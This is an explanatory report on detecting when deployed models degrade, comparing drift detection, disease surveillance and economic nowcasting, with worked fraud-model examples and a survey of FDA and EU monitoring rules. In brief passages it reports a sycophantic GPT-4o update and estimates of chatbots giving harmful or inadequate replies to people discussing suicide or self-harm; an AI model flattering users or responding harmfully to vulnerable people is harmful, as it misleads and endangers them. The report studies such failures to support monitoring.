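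A model nearly always fits its own data a little too well, so some surprise loss is normal. For a linear model with k coefficients, m fitting observations and a noise variance of s², the expected surprise loss is about 2ks²/m. With 5 coefficients, 100 observations and a variance of 1, that is 0.1. Subtracting it in the example lowers t to 1.69, which is still just high enough to signal a breakdown.

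The test is largely insensitive to changes that affect only the inputs. In one simulation, Giacomini and Rossi kept the relation between input and outcome constant but used the actual history of US unemployment as the input. An existing test for changes in a model's coefficients raised a false alarm every time, while their test correctly indicated that the model was reliable.

A breakdown, like any rise in loss, doesn't by itself show that the model needs replacing, because the outcome may only have become noisier. The test also needs actual outcomes, so its result arrives as late as any live metric. It suits a completed set of forecasts better than continuous monitoring, because repeating it every month would produce more false alarms than the stated 5%. CUSUM was designed for continuous monitoring.

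To get an earlier warning, Giacomini and Rossi looked for variables that predict the surprise losses. They studied the Phillips curve, a model that forecasts US inflation from unemployment and past inflation. Its forecast breakdowns were associated with volatile inflation and with changes in how the Federal Reserve set interest rates. They fitted these relationships to the same period they were explaining, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the breakdowns.

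The outcome also depended on the version of the data. Figures as first published gave strong evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one year ahead. Revised figures over a longer period gave some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts one month ahead, but none for longer ones.

### Business contacts and simple rules

Central banks also ask people how the economy is doing. Eight times a year, the Federal Reserve publishes the Beige Book, which summarizes reports from business and community leaders in its 12 districts. In *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment*, Garciga and Mitchell (2025) used software to score how positive or negative the text is, then turned the scores into recession probabilities for the previous, current and next month. Even an estimate for the previous month is useful because, they note, the committee that dates US recessions often announces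 a recession many months after it begins.

In tests that imitated real-time use, the scores gave reliable forecasts from the mid-1980s to the 2020 recession. Since then they have produced several false alarms. Garciga and Mitchell attribute these to a split between how the economy is doing and how business leaders feel about it. The Cleveland Fed's *Model based on Beige Book text predicts a 24% chance of recession* (2025) quotes their remark that these leaders "have felt the 'vibecession'", a popular term for gloom without a recession. The relation between the scores and the economy had changed, as it had between Google searches and flu.

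*Regional Economic Sentiment* (2024) found that differences between districts in the Beige Book improve recession forecasts beyond what the national average provides. *The Beige Book's Value for Forecasting Recessions*, from the Boston Fed, found that adding sentiment scores improved a model of recession risk over the next three months. Over 12 months, the scores did not clearly improve a model based on interest rates and bond prices.

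The Bank of England's regional agents spoke to at least 700 businesses in each reporting period in early 2021. They convert what they hear into scores, mostly calibrated against about twenty years of official data. In *Introducing the Agents scores*, Ellis and Pike (2005) report that, in hindsight, some scores correlate highly with official figures published later. Ellis and Pike also caution that the firms behind the scores change every month, so a score can move because the agents visited different firms.

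The agents' scores run from −5 to +5, which limits their usefulness in a crisis. The Bank of England's *Agents' summary of business conditions* (2021) reports that some scores reached the ends of the scale in 2020, where very different outcomes can receive the same score. For example, falls in sales of 20% and 40% might both be scored −5. The agents' written reports can still distinguish them, and Dwyer (2008), in *The Agents' scores*, considers this kind of insight more valuable than the scores.

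Simple rules avoid complicated models, but they also depend on past relationships between economic measures. The Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, signals a US recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous 12 months. The July 2024 figures met this threshold, but the economy kept growing.

Unemployment may have risen partly because more people were looking for work. Suppose 4 million people out of a workforce of 100 million are unemployed, and 600,000 newcomers start looking for jobs. Until they find work, the unemployment rate is 4.6% instead of 4%, which is enough to trigger the rule even though nobody has lost a job.

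The yield curve compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt. Long-term rates had fallen below short-term ones before every US recession since the late 1960s. They were lower again for most of the period from late 2022 to late 2024, but no recession began in those years. Long-term rates fall when investors expect the central bank to cut short-term rates, which they may do because a recession is coming or because high inflation is falling. The time between the signal and the recession has always varied, so the signal can be proved wrong only if it comes with a time limit.

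### Missing data in 2025 and 2026

Central banks still use nowcasting routinely. The New York Fed was still publishing its rebuilt nowcast in August 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center* page. The Bank of England has adopted a method that changes the relative weight of surveys and official data as each quarter's figures come in. *Nowcasting GDP at the Bank of England* reports that the method forecast better than several alternatives on data not used to fit it.

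The US government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 was a harder test because several agencies stopped collecting data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics canceled the October consumer price index and did not conduct the household survey used to calculate that month's unemployment rate (O'Trakoun, *Phantom Figures*, 2025). The FRED Blog expected some of the gaps to be permanent (*A blank space*, 2026).

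The Atlanta Fed's October 7 update to its GDPNow model used only one private business survey, according to a notice reproduced in MishTalk's *GDP for 2025 Q3 May Be Delayed. What Are the Current Estimates?* (2025). The bank postponed the next update until new monthly data became available. When the government shutdown then delayed the official third-quarter GDP figure, Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release* reported GDPNow's estimate of 3.9% instead.

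The statistics bureau published price levels for November but not for October, so nobody could calculate official monthly inflation for either month. The Cleveland Fed estimated both with its own model. According to its *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025), the bank kept the model's existing estimate for October and attributed the rest of the two-month price change to November. For example, if prices rose by 0.5% over the two months and the model's estimate for October was 0.3%, the estimate for November would be 0.2%. If October's true figure was 0.2%, the October estimate would be 0.1 points too high and the November estimate 0.1 points too low. The bank warns that both figures depend on the model and are not official.

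The New York Fed treated the price changes in October and November as unknowns whose combined total was known, and used its inflation model to estimate each one. Liberty Street Economics' *Seeing Through the Shutdown's Missing Inflation Data* (2026) reports that the model's estimate of November inflation fell by almost half, from 0.23% to 0.12%, when the November price index came out on December 18. The December index had the opposite effect, raising the estimate for December above the forecast the model had made in October.

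The November figures were probably too low because price collectors started late in the month, when many shops were offering holiday discounts. Many economists suspected this as soon as the figures appeared. The model could handle October's missing prices, but it treated November's distorted ones as accurate. When the researchers removed the November figures, the model showed inflation almost flat or rising slightly from September to November. They kept those figures in their main estimate because the distortion was temporary, and put the underlying annual rate at 2.83% in December, up from 2.55% in September.

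## How do the three fields differ, and which practices carry over?

Drift detection, disease surveillance and nowcasting all aim to reveal a change before the usual figures do, but they differ in what they look for. Drift detectors mostly test whether data have changed. Disease surveillance looks for the start of an event that people already worry about, such as a flu outbreak. Nowcasting estimates the delayed figure itself and gives a range around it. This is the closest of the three to what an operator usually wants to know, which is how well a model is working now.

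| | Drift detection | Disease surveillance | Nowcasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | How far recent data differ from reference data | Whether an outbreak has begun | A figure that isn't out yet, such as GDP |
| Does the truth arrive? | Late for some cases, never for others | Partly, since many infections never enter the count | Nearly always, followed by revisions |
| Independence of the data streams | Low: most come from the model's own inputs | High: sewage, helpline calls and laboratories | Moderate: separate surveys and agencies |
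| How researchers validate indicators | Mostly on artificial changes | Against past or simulated outbreaks | Against official figures, ideally using only data available at the time |
| Where human judgment enters | Setting thresholds and investigating alarms | Reporting odd cases and reviewing alarms | Choosing the series and interpreting revisions |
| Who must respond | Often nobody in particular | A public health agency | The committee that sets interest rates |

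Monitors are less likely to all miss the same change when their data come from independent sources. A fraud model's inputs, predictions and confidence all come from the same payment records, so monitoring them can't detect a change that those records don't show. Sewage samples and helpline calls have different weaknesses, so a change that doesn't show up in one may still show up in the other.

The fields also differ in what happens after an alarm. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". For hospitals, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that senior clinicians and safety teams regularly review alert rates, incident reports and clusters of cases in which doctors overrode the AI, and judge whether these reflect chance or a real change.

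### One fraud model, three questions

In an invented example, a bank's model clears 100,000 payments a day, of which 100 turn out to be fraudulent. Cardholders report 4% of these frauds on each of the first five days after the payment, a total of half within 20 days, and all of them by day 60, when the bank treats the labels as final. On March 1, a gang starts making fraudulent payments that look ordinary, and missed frauds double to 200 a day. The bank gets its final count of the frauds missed on March 1 on April 30.

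A drift detector would examine the payments themselves. It needs no labels and no guess about what kind of change to look for, so it could in principle respond on March 1. But the gang adds only one ordinary-looking payment per thousand, so the detector will probably miss the change. It may instead raise an alarm over a spring sale that brings in new customers but no extra fraud.

To copy disease surveillance, the bank would list the kinds of fraud it fears and count the daily reports of each. Suppose gift-card fraud normally brings four reports a day, and the gang buys gift cards. On March 4, the bank would receive about 16 reports, which would almost never happen by chance, and it would know which purchases to investigate. But the counts wouldn't rise if the gang bought something that isn't on the list. The counts also wouldn't show how much fraud the model is missing, because most victims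 wouldn't have noticed yet.

Health agencies have a nowcasting method that suits late fraud labels. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes late-reported data as a "reporting triangle". Each row is a date and each column a delay, so the rows for old dates are full and the rows for recent dates are mostly empty. Nowcasting fills in the missing part. In its simplest form,

estimated final count = reports so far / share of reports that usually arrive by now

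By March 6, cardholders have reported 40 frauds from March 1, compared with the usual 20. Since 20% of reports normally arrive within five days, the estimated total is 40/0.2 = 200, with a range of about 150 to 260. The bank learns 55 days before it gets the final count that missed fraud has roughly doubled.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the bank knows the reporting delays. Suppose fraud had stayed at 100 a day, but a new button in the bank's app had doubled the share of frauds reported within five days to 40%. The bank would again have 40 reports by March 6, and the nowcast would again be 200. By March 21, the bank would have about 100 reports if fraud had doubled, but fewer if people were only reporting it sooner. The mpox model adapts to such changes by learning the delays from recent data only. *Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021) notes that an earlier method for disease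 data can't pick up fast changes in the delays.

Treating accounts without a fraud label as honest can make a detector look much less precise than it is. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a payment-fraud detector that flagged 466 accounts. Only 81 had a confirmed fraud label, so its precision appeared to be 17%. A check of 20 of the other accounts found signs of payment fraud in all of them, which suggests that the true precision was at least 87%.

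This kind of nowcast works only if some labels arrive early. A lender whose borrowers default after a year gets almost no useful labels in the first weeks. It would have to estimate defaults from other signals, as central banks estimate GDP. Both kinds of estimate risk becoming unreliable after a regime change.

### Practices that carry over

The bank can calculate the nowcast only if it knows what share of reports normally arrives within five days. If its database overwrites a payment's label whenever the label changes, that information is lost. The bank can avoid this by storing data vintages, which here means recording the date each label arrived or changed. It can also use this record to test a new monitor fairly on past data. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes a similar record for medicine, covering the inputs, outputs, outcomes and user feedback for every use of a model.

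Central banks' practice of tracing each revision to its cause is useful here too. Suppose the bank's nowcast of missed frauds combines reports from the app with calls to its telephone line, and rises from 100 to 180 a day. If app reports account for 70 of the extra 80, an analyst who knows about the new button can discount most of the rise, which wouldn't be possible with a single drift score.

The bank should also write down why it expects each signal to lead, so it can check the explanation. If customers discover fraud when they read their monthly statements, fraud reports should cluster in the days after the statements go out. If they don't, the explanation is wrong and the lead may not last.

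Data streams collected independently of the model can reveal changes that the operator isn't looking for. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 137,154 posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support, or feeling attached to it, began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper's monitor finds topics in the posts and tests each day whether a chosen topic has grown by more than a set factor. When run on the past data, it detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before a sycophantic update drew public attention to GPT-4o's behavior.

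The researchers got that result in hindsight, after they had already found the rise in the same posts. Reddit users also aren't typical of ChatGPT users, and people post more about what seems new or upsetting than about what they do most. But that bias can be informative. Emotional use featured in at least 30% of the forum's main complaints about GPT-5 in the week after its release, although such use made up only about 2% of messages in OpenAI's records.

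Scoring alarms against dated events can show that a plausible indicator doesn't work. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied disease surveillance methods to the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. They could check the results for self-driving cars against California's official records, because companies testing there must report every collision within ten days.

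The two sources hardly agreed. Their monthly counts had a correlation of 0.12, which rose only to 0.20 when one series was shifted by two months. The researchers also used each source separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Only two of the five turning points in the official series appeared in the news-based one. Incidents took an average of 170 days to enter the database, but delay alone can't explain the mismatch, because no shift of up to six months produced a significant correlation.

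Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the database using what they know about the industry. They illustrate this by tracing when companies began and stopped operating in California, but they didn't test whether a panel of experts would reach the right answers.

Epidemiologists also divide cases by the number of people exposed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* for US conversations in which people sought a chatbot's help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those with a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with such a response therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. The researchers extrapolated these figures from OpenAI's data to all chatbots, and after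 accounting for uncertainty, they put the probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen at only 59%.

### Adverse-event reporting and sentinel sampling

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System collects reports of possible side effects from patients, health workers and manufacturers. Officials look for side effects that appear unusually often in the reports, and have found several this way. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar system for AI and stresses that somebody has to analyze the reports together. The US consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the company concerned, which must reply, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement that resulted from patterns across its complaints.

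The closest thing to a test of this idea used vaccine reports. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, look for groups that are overrepresented among people who report harm. Their method flags a group when

group's share of reports > β × group's share of users

where β is a factor chosen in advance. Some groups may simply report more readily. If a group's ratio of reports to actual harms is at most b times the average, its true risk is at least β/b times the average. With β = 1.75 and b = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

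The researchers replayed reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Of 29 groups defined by age and sex, the method first flagged men aged 18 to 29, whose higher risk later studies confirmed. This took 34 to 111 reports, depending on the version of the test and the value of β, and the last report needed arrived between February 22 and April 20, 2021. The researchers chose myocarditis knowing it was a real side effect, although case reports published by doctors had raised the suspicion early that year. The method also found known disparities in mortgage decisions. A bank could use it to check whether its fraud model wrongly blocks some customers more than others.

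Hospitals and clinics have tried simpler reporting systems on AI scribes, which write notes from conversations between doctors and patients. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) covers 107 comments that users of one scribe submitted over about three months. The project team linked each comment to an investigation and recorded the outcome. Some comments led to a fix, such as a new instruction to distinguish past medication orders from current ones. Others showed that the clinician had misunderstood how the system worked. In one unsolved case, data from different patients was mixed together. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) treats clinicians' comments as signs that a problem exists, not as a measure of how common it is. Neither trial shows that comments came before a metric declined.

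Wider reporting would probably need legal backing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends an adverse-event system that takes reports from developers and users. According to Mengesha and colleagues, only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI incident reports as of May 2026, and the two state laws apply to only a handful of developers.

Sentinel sampling is another candidate, but it appears to be untested for AI. In disease surveillance, a fixed set of clinics tests patients the same way all year, so that changes in testing elsewhere don't distort the trend. A bank could similarly ask a fixed panel of cardholders each week to confirm their payments. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes "sentinel surveillance" for medical AI, but its sentinel is software that intercepts risky proposals from an AI system and can file a safety report.

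### Where the analogy fails

Diseases and economies last much longer than models. England's outbreak algorithm compares each week with the previous five years, and the New York Fed estimates its nowcast from data since 1985. If a bank replaces its fraud model every 90 days and waits 60 days for labels, it retires each model with final results for only the first 30 days of use. Definitions also change faster in fraud detection, since a bank can redefine fraud between models. The bank can still carry some knowledge over to the next model, such as the pattern of reporting delays, which depends mainly on cardholders and the bank's reporting system.

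Viruses evolve, but fraudsters can study a monitor and deliberately avoid it. If the gang kept its payments so small that only 2% of its victims noticed within five days, the bank would have 22 reports by March 6 instead of 40, and the nowcast would be 110 instead of 200. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that adversaries can get around most methods for tracking the use and spread of AI. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't determine the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams with their method, partly because attackers don't announce their attempts and failed attacks go unreported.

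A model's outputs can also change the outcomes that its operator measures, as in the hospital readmission example. This happens in the other fields too, such as when a central bank prevents a slump by responding to a pessimistic nowcast. But a fraud model can also remove the evidence about individual cases, because the bank never gets the usual label for a payment that the model blocks. Prati and de Faria explain that missing labels only delay a metric if they are unrelated to both the model's decisions and the true answers. Otherwise they bias the metric, and waiting doesn't help. For example, the count of missed frauds would never show that the model had started blocking thousands of honest customers.

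The bank can get those labels by asking the owners of 50 randomly chosen blocked cards each day whether they made the payment. Suppose the share of blocked payments that were really fraudulent fell from 60% to 40%. Allowing one false alarm a year, the delay formula ln(γ)/D gives a detection delay of about 120 answers, which the bank would collect in less than three days. Random checks work less well for cleared payments because fraud is so rare among them. Even with 1,000 checks a day, the bank would take about 33 days to detect that missed fraud had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of payments, much longer than the nowcast needed.

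Operators can also run experiments that economists can't, since no central bank can repeat a quarter with different interest rates. Solozobov describes how the payment company Adyen runs "ghost" models alongside the one in use to see where they diverge. A bank could keep its previous model running alongside the new one and score both against the same labels. If both get worse at the same time, the environment has probably changed. If only the new model gets worse, the bank should first look for a fault in that model.

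## When is an early alarm worth acting on?

An early alarm is worth acting on if the harm a response would probably prevent outweighs the likely burden of responding to a false alarm. Harmful changes are rare, so even a good monitor can raise mostly false alarms. Such a monitor is still useful if the operator starts with a response that takes little effort and waits for stronger evidence before taking more demanding steps. Neither US nor EU rules currently specify which early signals an operator should watch.

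### Why most alarms are false

In an invented example, a harmful change begins in 5% of weeks. A monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those weeks and in 10% of the others. Over 1,000 weeks, it raises 40 alarms in the 50 weeks with a harmful change and 95 in the 950 weeks without one. Its positive predictive value is therefore 40/(40 + 95), or about 30%.

The operator would typically get seven alarms a year, two of them for harmful changes, and would miss one harmful change about every two years. Some of the false alarms are correct responses to harmless changes, as when the chest X-ray monitor detected shifts that could not alter a prediction.

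Bayes' rule gives the same result and makes it easy to add evidence. Before the alarm, the odds of a harmful change are 5 to 95. The alarm multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 80/10 = 8, which gives odds of 40 to 95, or a probability of about 30%.

### When a second indicator helps

If the operator adds a second indicator with the same two rates and independent errors, both indicators will raise an alarm in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of harmful weeks and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of other weeks. Over 1,000 weeks, that makes 32 real alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about 77% of joint alarms are real, compared with 64% for the better of the two wastewater methods described earlier. If the first indicator raises an alarm and the second doesn't, the probability of a harmful change falls from 30% to 9%.

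The drawback is that the operator now misses 36% of harmful changes instead of 20%. If the operator instead acts when either indicator raises an alarm, they catch 96% of harmful changes, but only 21% of alarms are real.

Indicators computed from the same data don't provide this gain. Suppose a bank monitors the average payment and its fraud model's average score. A spring sale raises the average payment, which also moves the scores because the model uses the amount as an input. The second indicator might also raise an alarm for 70% of the first one's false alarms and 90% of its real ones. In 1,000 weeks, the two would then raise 36 real joint alarms and 66.5 false ones, so only 35% would be real. The second alarm multiplies the odds of a harmful change by 90/70, or 1.3, instead of 8.

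Data from another source, such as calls to the bank's telephone line, are more likely to be independent. But a sale that brings in new customers may also bring in more calls. The operator can check for this by counting the past weeks in which both indicators raised a false alarm. If the errors were independent, both would do so in the same week about once every two years. In the example of the average payment and the average score, it would happen three or four times a year.

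### Choosing a threshold from the costs

Since a lower threshold means earlier detection but more false alarms, the best choice depends on the cost of a missed change, of each day's delay and of a false alarm:

average weekly cost = 0.05 × (share missed × cost of a miss + share detected × days to detect × cost per day) + 0.95 × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a harmful change costs $10,000 a day until the operator responds. Labels reveal it after 40 days, so a missed change costs $400,000. The table compares three thresholds at three possible costs of a false alarm.

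| Threshold | Changes detected | Days to detect | False-alarm rate | Weekly cost if a false alarm costs $1,000 | If it costs $30,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2 | 30% | $2,235 | $10,500 | $30,450 |
| Middle | 80% | 4 | 10% | $5,695 | $8,450 | $15,100 |
| High | 50% | 8 | 1% | $12,010 | $12,285 | $12,950 |
| No monitor | 0% | – | – | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |

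A low alarm threshold is justified when the first response to an alarm is cheap. If an alarm leads only to a $1,000 check, the low threshold is the cheapest by far, even though six out of seven alarms are false. But if every alarm takes the model out of service at a cost of $100,000, the low threshold is worse than having no monitor.

For a single alarm, a response is better than waiting for the labels if

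probability that the alarm is real > F / (F + B)

where F is the cost of responding to a false alarm and B is the loss that the response prevents if the alarm is real. At the middle threshold, the alarm comes on day 4, so B is 36 days' harm, or $360,000. A shutdown that costs $100,000 is then worthwhile if the probability exceeds 22%. The alarm's 30% would be enough if the only choices were to shut down or wait.

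Checking first is usually better still. If a reliable check costs $1,000 and takes a day, its expected cost is $1,000 plus 30% of a day's harm, or $4,000 in total. The check also avoids a 70% chance of an unnecessary shutdown, for an expected saving of $70,000. If the harm exceeds about $230,000 a day, the operator should shut down first and check afterwards. Severe harm to patients could also justify shutting down first.

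### A graded response

The table sets out a sequence of responses that runs roughly from the cheapest to the most disruptive.

| Response | What it achieves | Evidence for going further |
|---|---|---|
| Check the pipeline | Finds missing fields, changed codes and new versions | No fault, or a fault too small to explain the alarm |
| Label a targeted sample of recent cases | Shows whether errors have risen | More errors than in older cases chosen the same way |
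| Test the affected group | Shows how large the harm is | Performance below a limit set in advance |
| Warn users | Lets people double-check the model's outputs | Users can't check the outputs, or harm continues |
| Narrow the model's use | Sends the affected cases to people | The change looks lasting, or people can't handle all the cases |
| Revert or retrain | Replaces the model | The replacement does better on recent labeled cases |

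The operator checks the pipeline first because the check may take only hours and a fault there calls for a repair, not a new model. If the records show no fault, a few labels can settle most of the remaining doubt. Suppose the model normally errs on 10% of the kind of case that set off the alarm, and a harmful change would raise that to 30%. The operator starts with a 30% probability that the alarm reflects a harmful change and has experts label 40 recent cases.

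| Errors among 40 cases | Probability of a harmful change |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 9 | 77% |
| 12 | 99.5% |

With four errors, the operator can stop and record a false alarm, which also improves the estimate of the monitor's false-alarm rate. With eight, it makes sense to label more cases. Nine errors are about as strong evidence of a change as a second, independent alarm.

The older cases used for comparison must be of the same kind as the recent ones. Unusual cases are often harder, so a sample of the oddest recent payments would show a high error rate even in a normal week.

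Twelve errors in 40 cases can show that something is wrong, but they are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 18% to 45%. If the operator tests 200 cases from the affected group and finds 60 errors, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%, which is precise enough to compare with a limit such as 20%.

The operator should wait for this kind of evidence before warning users, unless the possible harm is severe. If the operator warned users after every alarm, 70% of the warnings would be false, and users might learn to ignore them. The operator should also identify the affected cases in the warning, so that a doctor, for example, knows which patients to recheck. If users can't judge the outputs themselves, the operator should stop using the model for those cases or require a person to approve its outputs.

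An operator that can't get early labels, such as the lender, has to rely on separate sources of evidence. It can still choose a response that is easy to undo, such as offering smaller loans to applicants from the affected industry.

The last row of the first table combines two remedies: reverting to the previous version and retraining. Reverting can fix a bad update, but it rarely fixes a regime change, because the previous version usually learned from even older data. Retraining can help with a regime change, but only once the operator has enough reliable data from the new environment.

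### Why retraining at the first alarm can do harm

If a broken pipeline caused the alarm, retraining will fit the model to faulty data, as in the earlier example of an app with broken sound.

More subtly, late labels can corrupt the data used for retraining. In the earlier fraud example, cardholders reported 20% of frauds within five days and half within 20. If the bank retrained on the latest 20 days and counted every unreported payment as honest, about 70% of the frauds in its training data would be labeled honest, and the new model would learn to treat the gang's payments as safe.

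A change can also be temporary. A shop that retrains its sales model on a week of panic buying may order too much stock for months. If the operator also resets the monitor's reference data when retraining the model, the alarm stops even if the problem remains.

A safer method is to train a candidate model without deploying it. Once recent cases have reliable labels, the operator can compare the candidate with the current model on those that neither has trained on. The candidate should also do well on older cases, because the old conditions may return.

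### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

Operators can't just look up a threshold for acting on an early alarm. In March 2026, Rao and colleagues sorted the problems into gaps (neglected areas), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions. They based this on a review of 87 papers and three workshops in April and May 2025, which drew 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 people at a larger meeting.

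Detecting drift and declining performance is one of the barriers. One participant asked how to tell when a model "becomes stale", and another asked how drift monitoring should change when operators intervene more quickly. The lack of reliable ground-truth labels is also a barrier.

Information sharing is lacking. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless they tell it, and companies have reasons to keep unfavorable information to themselves. Participants were also unsure where to report bad model behavior that is not a conventional security flaw. One complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage.

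How often to monitor remains an open question, as does whether to check on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. More frequent checks are not always better, because a larger share of the alarms can be false. In the first example, one harmful change occurs in 20 weeks, or 140 days. If the operator checked daily with the same detection and false-alarm rates, only about 5% of alarms would be real. To keep that share at 30%, the daily false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.4%.

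Participants also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction. Rao and colleagues list setting baselines and thresholds as a gap but propose no values. Responsibility is also unsettled, and one participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" An operator can answer that question in advance by naming who may take each step in the graded response.

These findings record what participants said and what papers released by June 2025 contained. They don't measure how many organizations monitor their models or how well they do it.

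### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. In draft guidance from January 2025, it wrote that manufacturers generally "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). This is a recommendation, not a legal requirement. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

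The FDA has shown interest in earlier signals. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patient demographics and data inputs among the possible causes of declining performance. The FDA also asks how manufacturers detect changes in inputs and outputs, and what prompts them to evaluate a device more closely, but it presents these as questions for discussion, not as expectations.

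Industry groups told the FDA that existing quality rules should cover the monitoring of AI devices, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those rules include collecting feedback and handling complaints, which can't reveal a change that users don't notice.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI and again asked for views on monitoring after release. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

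One possible response to an alarm is to change the model, and the FDA has finalized guidance on planning such changes in advance. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates the final version to August 18, 2025. A manufacturer describes future modifications in a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make them without a new application. A plan that covers retraining could therefore shorten the time between confirming a regime change and installing a better model.

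None of these documents creates a general duty to monitor input drift, data provenance or the mix of patients.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets out the monitoring duty that the EU's AI Act imposes on providers of high-risk AI systems. Providers must follow a documented monitoring plan, actively collect and analyze performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyze how it interacts with other AI systems.

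Under Article 72, the provider chooses the indicators. The data may come from the organizations that use the system or from other sources, so a provider could include user mix or provenance, but the article mentions neither. The Act covers serious incidents separately. Like the FDA's documents, the Act therefore doesn't expressly require any early indicator beyond data on performance, compliance and incidents.

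The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation also dropped plans for a binding monitoring template. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

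It is less clear whether the monitoring duty applies in the meantime. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, so the duty has little practical effect until those apply.

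Systems already on the market when the Chapter III rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A change in environment doesn't alter a system's design, so a credit-scoring model that private lenders start using in November 2027 could stay outside the monitoring duty however much its environment changes.
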